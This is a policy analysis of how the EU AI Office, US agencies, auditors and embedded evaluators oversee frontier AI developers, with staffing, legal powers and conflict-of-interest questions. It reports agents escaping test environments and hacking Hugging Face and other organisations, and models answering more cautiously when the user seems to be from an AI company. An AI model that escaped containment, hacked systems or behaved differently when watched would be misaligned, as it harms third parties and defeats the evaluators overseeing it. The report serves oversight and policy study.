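The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. Article 53 requires all of them to document their models. Article 55 also requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce their models' "systemic risks", meaning possible large-scale harm such as a biological attack or a model acting outside human control.

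| Article | Power |
| --- | --- |
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the documents aren't enough or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

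The maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of Article 92. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of the Commission's tests, which keeps the test questions secret.

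The regulation also lets the Commission act quickly, as the US government did when it forced Fable offline. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Unlike the US Commerce Department, it would need initial evidence that the developer had broken the AI Act. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and, if asked, give the company access to the evidence. The company's engineers will look for mistakes in those findings, so the AI Office needs staff who can defend them.

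The AI Office prefers to start by talking to developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice". If the dialogues don't work, the Office may use its formal powers.

### Staff, pay and vacancies

The office has 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, had told the European Parliament in June that the safety team had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). On either count, the safety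 team is less than half the size of the technical staff at Britain's AISI, which has no law to enforce.

The AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, but the office was still 15 short of that seven months after the deadline.

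The AI Office's job advertisements at the time offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, which makes the salaries better than they look, but the advertised maximum is still well below those at AISI and the US Tech Force. The office can hire only EU citizens, while AISI can take people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. The office also faces political pressure to balance recruits from the 27 member states. Hiring takes several months, and Transformer reported that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two members of staff left for AISI in 2025, although the AI Office had also recruited a safety specialist from there.

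Two of the office's most important technical posts stayed empty for a long time. The safety team had no head from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The deadline to apply for lead scientific adviser was December 2024, but the post was still vacant the following May despite dozens of applications (Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). The Commission announced in August 2026 that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

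The AI Office may get more staff. When enforcement began, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that 38 additional staff would start monitoring AI companies. But the Commission had only proposed these posts, Soares reported, and they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The Commission has advertised about 40 contract positions in two of the office's units, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

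The office's workload is growing too. It now also supervises AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its staff therefore have to check whether chatbots tell users they are talking to a machine, as well as whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

### The scientific panel and paid contractors

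A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office for free. They serve for two years at a time, and most work at universities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of them can send the office a formal alert about a model, which allows the office to demand information, run an evaluation or require changes. The panel isn't limited to EU citizens, so the office can consult people it couldn't hire. Its members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the code of practice that developers follow.

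The AI Office pays contractors for regular work on evaluations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported that the Office put out a €9.08 million tender in 2025. Five of the six contracts cover specific dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth covers software and cloud services for testing AI agents.

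The European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety* requires contractors to work out how a model could cause harm, build tests that only the Commission can see, and brief officials on new developments. It also allows the AI Office to order difficult evaluations when it needs them, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

A group led by FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, won the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Its main partners are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk. Three subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, will help over the contract's three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI will also attack models' safeguards under the contract on manipulation.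 The consultancy Technopolis is working on sociotechnical risks until the end of 2028 with partners including TNO and Algorithm Audit, according to its announcement, *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026).

At least one of these contractors has also worked with a frontier developer. SecureBio helped develop some of the virology tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4, according to the model's 2025 system card. SecureBio also won an earlier contract from CAISI (SecureBio (2026)). Few such specialists exist, and it would be wasteful for every government to train its own. But if SecureBio overlooked a way of misusing a model, the developer and both governments could miss it too.

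The Commission's rules deal with conflicts of interest case by case. Before it appoints an independent expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Automatically disqualifying anyone with such a contract would leave the office with few people to choose from, because developers hire many of the same specialists. The same problem can arise on the scientific panel. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can look for such links.

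The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, helps the AI Office with questions of method. Between September 2024 and June 2025 it organised a group of experts to work out which models count as general-purpose and which might pose systemic risks (Joint Research Centre, 2025). It also wrote a paper in *Science* with the office about how much testing regulators should require (Joint Research Centre, 2026). This work helps the office set its rules, but testing a model the week a developer releases it is a different task.

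### How the code of practice works

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to give developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta hasn't signed, but Christoph writes that it still has to obey the Act and can expect more requests for information than the signatories.

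The code leaves most of the testing to developers. A developer works out how its model could cause large-scale harm, tests it for those dangers and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and sends the AI Office a report explaining its decision.

This division of work is sensible because the developer has the model months before anyone else does, and the AI Office couldn't run a full set of tests on every new release. But it means the office's main job is to judge other people's tests, which takes much the same knowledge as designing them.

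The AI Office needs technical expertise to interpret developers' test results. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all 20 attempts to break into a simulated company network. That result is statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 14%. Even at a 3% success rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The Office would also need to know how much computing each attempt was allowed, since AISI found that tests with little computing can understate the danger. It would have to check whether the safeguards were switched off and whether the network looked like a real one.

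The code requires developers to bring in independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip this step if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

The AI Office needs expertise to police both exceptions. A developer can support a claim of similar safety partly by showing that two models have similar benchmark scores, which proves little if the benchmark is saturated. The second exception is hard to check because qualified evaluators are scarce, so the AI Office would have to know the market well enough to tell whether a developer had made a serious effort to find one.

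### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 31 July Anthropic said its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August.

Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This suggests that someone at the office read the documents closely enough to notice what was missing, but outsiders cannot check this because neither the documents nor the requests are public.

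Virkkunen has described the requests in general terms. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she told a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October that the first ones had gone to the makers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, including whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape from; evaluation by outsiders; and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hacked any organisations in the EU.

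On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says they could open later that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission therefore hadn't used its power to evaluate the models. It can do that without opening a formal investigation, but it needs one to impose a fine.

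The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act doesn't cover these tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before their release. Lawyers argued in October that this exemption puts both incidents outside the AI Office's authority, because they happened during testing.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The exemption also covers only unreleased models, so it wouldn't protect a company running further tests on a model already on sale.

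One practical reason to read the exemption broadly is that developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it. Another is that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed what had happened, and if the Commission fines them, other companies may be slower to report their own accidents. But exempting every test before release would leave a large gap, because an escaped agent can do as much damage to a hospital's computers before the model goes on sale as afterwards.

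The AI Office's technical staff will have to judge the companies' answers, though they can't settle the legal question. They need to know how the developers isolated the models, what warnings the developers missed and whether the fixes would prevent another escape. The safety team's strength in cybersecurity should help. If the written answers aren't enough, the office could ask for access to the models and repeat the tests in a simulated environment, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra.

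### Does legal power bring expertise?

One argument for giving a regulator powers before it has the expertise to use them is that it will gain the expertise once it has them. Companies have to answer its questions, so its staff learn from every case. New duties also give it a reason to ask for money, and engineers may prefer to work where developers have to act on their findings.

The AI Office's record partly supports this. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote in the European Business Review that the office had about 85 staff in December 2024, of whom 30 worked on the AI Act. In July 2026 it had 145, and the Commission cited the new enforcement work in requesting 38 more. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic also show how having power can help a regulator learn, since the office could insist on answers after the voluntary documents fell short.

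Critics think the office's powers mean little without enough experts to use them. Voss argued that the safety and compliance teams alone needed at least 200 people. The two teams had 72 in total in July. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph, who calls the office "significantly underresourced". An office with too few experts might accept a weak report because nobody noticed its flaws, or order a change that made a model no safer.

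The office's history supports the critics' argument about timing. The AI Act had already given it the job of enforcement when it opened in 2024, but it still spent 18 months without a head of safety. AISI had no legal powers, yet it built a larger technical team by paying more and hiring foreigners. Legal powers may help the office attract staff, but they don't remove the pay scales and nationality rules that limit who it can hire.

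The AI Office could get more from a small staff by concentrating on a few companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should focus on the developers of the most capable models and use its powers early, because the first three to six months would set the tone for years. SaferAI is one of the office's contractors, so it may gain from more enforcement work, but the advice is reasonable. Fewer than ten companies build frontier models, so a staff of 72 can learn a lot about each of them.

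The Commission has followed a similar course before. It opened proceedings against the social media platform X within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph notes that it issued no fines in the first year but that companies began to take the law more seriously. However, the team enforcing that law was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition cases.

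The Commission will also have to decide how much political trouble a case is worth. After it announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A weak technical case against OpenAI or Anthropic, which are also American, would be easy for Washington to attack and would make it harder for the Commission to bring the next one.

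## Outside auditors and government evaluators inside companies

Unlike the European Commission, the US government can't demand access to a model, and its civilian testing office, now called CAISSI, had only about 30 staff in mid-2026. That September, President Trump backed a different approach, in which companies hire inspectors to check their frontier models.

### The White House accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The executives represented Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had proposed the idea and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, but neither company signed.

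Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
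3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Its text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law later.

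The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that oversees the accord. They promised to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

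This timetable lets a company hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The auditor could help write them, but would then be judging its own work.

The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses the company's controls, but the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the auditor will "monitor model safety". Suppose a company forbids agents under test from reaching the internet. Auditing that control means checking that the rule exists, that staff follow it and that an alarm sounds when an agent breaks it. Testing the model means putting an agent in the test environment and seeing whether it can get out. A good accounting firm could do much of the audit, but very few organisations can do the test. The change in wording may just be loose drafting,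 but a company could cite it to justify hiring either kind of firm.

### Who writes the standards and reads the report

The companies write the standards. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, they have promised to meet regularly to agree on best practice, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, may let them set up a self-regulatory body. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body before the accord. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces those talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

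FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves most of its rules. A similar body for AI would need a public supervisor whose staff could tell a strict testing rule from a lenient one.

White House officials think the companies are best placed to work out the details. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes one who said "these people are not 12-year-olds" but complained that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything".

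Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026), the head of an auditing firm objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules could bring it business, but she is right. A company could keep its promise by commissioning either a month of attacks on its newest model or a review of its paperwork.

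The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four layers requires the auditor to publish its findings or send them to the government, so an agency choosing between Claude and ChatGPT might learn only that both companies had hired an auditor. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

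Still, the accord brought in Meta, which was not among the five companies that had testing agreements with CAISSI. It also publicly commits the six companies to outside checks that no federal law requires.

### Who could do the work

The best-known candidate is METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers. Apollo Research, one of the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, specialises in testing whether models deceive their users. Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking abilities, raised $80 million from investors in 2025 and works for several leading developers. Scale AI builds tests for companies and governments.

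Accounting and consulting firms have far more people but less experience with frontier models. The American accountants' professional body now offers a service with AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. According to Desai, the service pairs a standard accountants' report on data controls with technical tests of agents, which AIUC repeats every quarter. Booz Allen, a large government contractor, also evaluates AI for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model writes insecure software.

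Refusing developers' money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that accounting rules would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, CAISI's former head of AI safety, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined the board after the investigation ended. These ties show how few people work in this field, though they are not evidence that METR softened a finding. A government that banned every such connection might struggle to find anyone qualified.

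### DualChem, a test built by a supplier

CAISSI has already relied on a commercial company to build a test. It announced a joint research agreement with Scale AI in February 2025, and Scale published the first result, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, on 28 October 2026. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

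DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic, and their answers could help someone make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models often rated the danger of a question differently from the experts. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a possible harmful use. Models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although Scale's researchers had expected them to.

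An official can't turn these numbers into a decision without help from a chemist who knows which mistakes matter and how easily a novice could catch them. Suppose a dangerous procedure needs five correct answers in a row, and the model's errors are independent. A model with 50% accuracy would get all five right about 3% of the time, and one with 67% accuracy about 14% of the time. That difference matters less if the user can recognise a wrong answer and ask again, but a novice might not notice the mistake until the experiment failed.

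The arrangement gave the government a test on a subject it chose, which it might not have been able to build alone. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. He also said the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

Relying on Scale has two main risks. The first is a conflict of interest, because Scale also works for private companies, and Meta, whose models a government would want to test, bought 49% of it in 2025. Nothing suggests that this influenced DualChem, but the government would need its own chemists to be sure. The second is lock-in. Someone has to keep writing new questions as old ones leak or become too easy, and if only Scale can do that, CAISI will have to accept its terms or do without an up-to-date test.

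### When the audited company pays

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason not to upset the client. Microsoft's FedRAMP assessors, for example, reportedly shared their doubts with officials in private. Without lying, an auditor can agree to leave out the most worrying system, run tests that the model is likely to pass, or describe a serious fault in mild language. The growing market for AI audits creates the same incentive, since the companies being graded pay for the audits, as The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) notes.

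One remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their auditors directly. The best evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with several hundred factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally picked and paid their own auditors, who often reported that pollution was just below the legal limit when it wasn't. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

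The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. It also dealt with a simpler problem, because a pollution inspector can measure smoke against a legal limit, while there is no agreed limit for how willing a model may be to deceive people. The repeat measurements also required independent people who knew how to take them, so doing the same for frontier models would require more evaluators.

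A similar scheme for AI would cost the companies little. If each of the six signatories paid $10 million a year, less than Anthropic spends on staff in a day, the shared fund would have $60 million, six times CAISI's regular budget. A public body could draw auditors at random from a separate list for each kind of risk, so that a chemistry specialist didn't end up testing cyber defences. But if the chemistry list had only two names, the draw would add little independence.

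Licensing would set minimum qualifications and let the government remove bad auditors, but it works only if the licensing body can recognise poor work. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's national security centre, as assessors for the NSA's tests. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. They already have secure buildings and technical staff.

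However, the centres the Federation names work under contracts with the Pentagon, so they have a different loyalty. They would be well suited to judging a secret cyber test, but less convincing as judges of whether Anthropic's model was safer than OpenAI's, given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Some proposals would put evaluators inside the companies permanently. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the development of more capable models and proposed using embedded evaluators to check that they did. He committed Anthropic to giving a team from an organisation such as METR access similar to that of its own employees. The team could report incidents and study how the company trains its models as well as the finished models.

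This would address a weakness in outside testing. The EU's inquiries concern agents that escaped during tests, and an evaluator who sees a model only shortly before release would miss such an escape. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

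But Chiodo also worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would help, but it would remove people just as they had learned how the company worked.

Amodei promised evaluators the right to publish. Anthropic could redact information that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Some redaction is reasonable, because the company has secrets that an attacker could use. An independent person with the right clearance could decide disputed cases, which would make it harder for the company to hide an embarrassing result.

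Treating evaluators like employees may even change how models respond to them. Krywko reports that in August the nonprofit Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be from an AI company. The effect was small on average, but an evaluator with a company account would want to repeat some tests while posing as an ordinary customer.

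Amodei compared his plan to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Those supervisors answer to a public authority with legal powers, but METR has only the access that Anthropic grants it, and SE Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw it. In a serious dispute, METR could publish what it knew and leave, but it couldn't make Anthropic stop training a model.

### What the laws would demand of the state

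Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

At the federal level, the draft Great American AI Act would require developers to hire auditors licensed by CAISSI, though Transformer notes that it wouldn't require them to follow the auditors' recommendations. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three newer proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. None of the federal proposals had become law by early December.

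The table gives rough estimates of the skilled staff each route would need, assuming eight large developers and 44 working weeks per person each year.

| Route | Main requirement | The state's work | Skilled staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Read the audits closely and follow up on problems | 3–5 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Auditor with a federal licence | License auditors, inspect their work and repeat some tests | 15–20 |
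| FRONTIER Act | Federal evaluations and a power to block, but no binding safety standards | Test about half of major releases | 30–75 |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Test every major release | 60–150 |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Place 5–10 people in each company, and test about half of major releases | 70–155 |

The Illinois estimate assumes that two specialists spend six weeks on each company's audit. That takes 96 weeks of work, or just over two full-time jobs, not counting time to investigate problems. The state could comply with fewer people by filing the reports unread, but it would then learn very little from the audits.

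Under the MONITOR Act, the government would need 29 full-time testers if each developer released four major models a year and ten people spent four weeks testing each one. With ten releases per developer, it would need 73. The table doubles these figures to include the people who build the tests, run the computers and defend decisions in court. A regulator could approve minor updates more quickly, but someone would have to decide which updates were minor.

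The SAFE AI Act might need more people than the table shows. Chiodo argues that an audit team should have an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can properly audit work they don't understand. Most of the bill's measures wouldn't start for 18 months, which would give the government some time to recruit.

CAISSI could probably manage the licensing route if Congress funded more staff, but its present staff couldn't approve every release and keep doing their existing work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, arguing that requirements such as outside audits have unstated prerequisites. A law can set a date for the first audit, but the audit will be worth little if nobody has agreed on the tests or trained people to judge them.

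### Can auditors replace public experts?

Private auditors can pay higher salaries than the government can, and a good auditor can use the same methods for several developers. The United States doesn't send civil servants to check every large company's accounts, so requiring them to test every AI model might seem strange.

The government employs people to write accounting rules for its own agencies and to investigate fraud, and it supervises private auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Those firms already had published standards, professional exams and decades of experience, but AI auditors have much less of each.

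Audits would therefore reduce the number of public experts a government needs more than the skill they must have. In the estimates above, supervising auditors takes 15 to 20 people, while approving every release takes at least 60. Like the EU's AI Office, the smaller group would still need people who could design a frontier evaluation themselves.

A rush to hire auditors could also draw experts out of government. Six large companies promised in early December to hire an auditor by the end of the month, and the auditors they choose may recruit from CAISSI or AISI. If ten experienced people left CAISSI for better-paid auditing jobs, the country would have as many evaluators as before, but CAISSI would have lost a third of its staff.

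Agencies can get more from these audits without waiting for Congress. Before renewing a contract, a large department could ask the developer for the auditor's full report, including what the audit left out and which version of the model it covered. A developer might refuse a small office but would find it harder to refuse the Pentagon, or GSA acting for the whole government. The department would need at least one person who could read the report and notice, for example, that the auditor had tested a version of the model the department no longer used.
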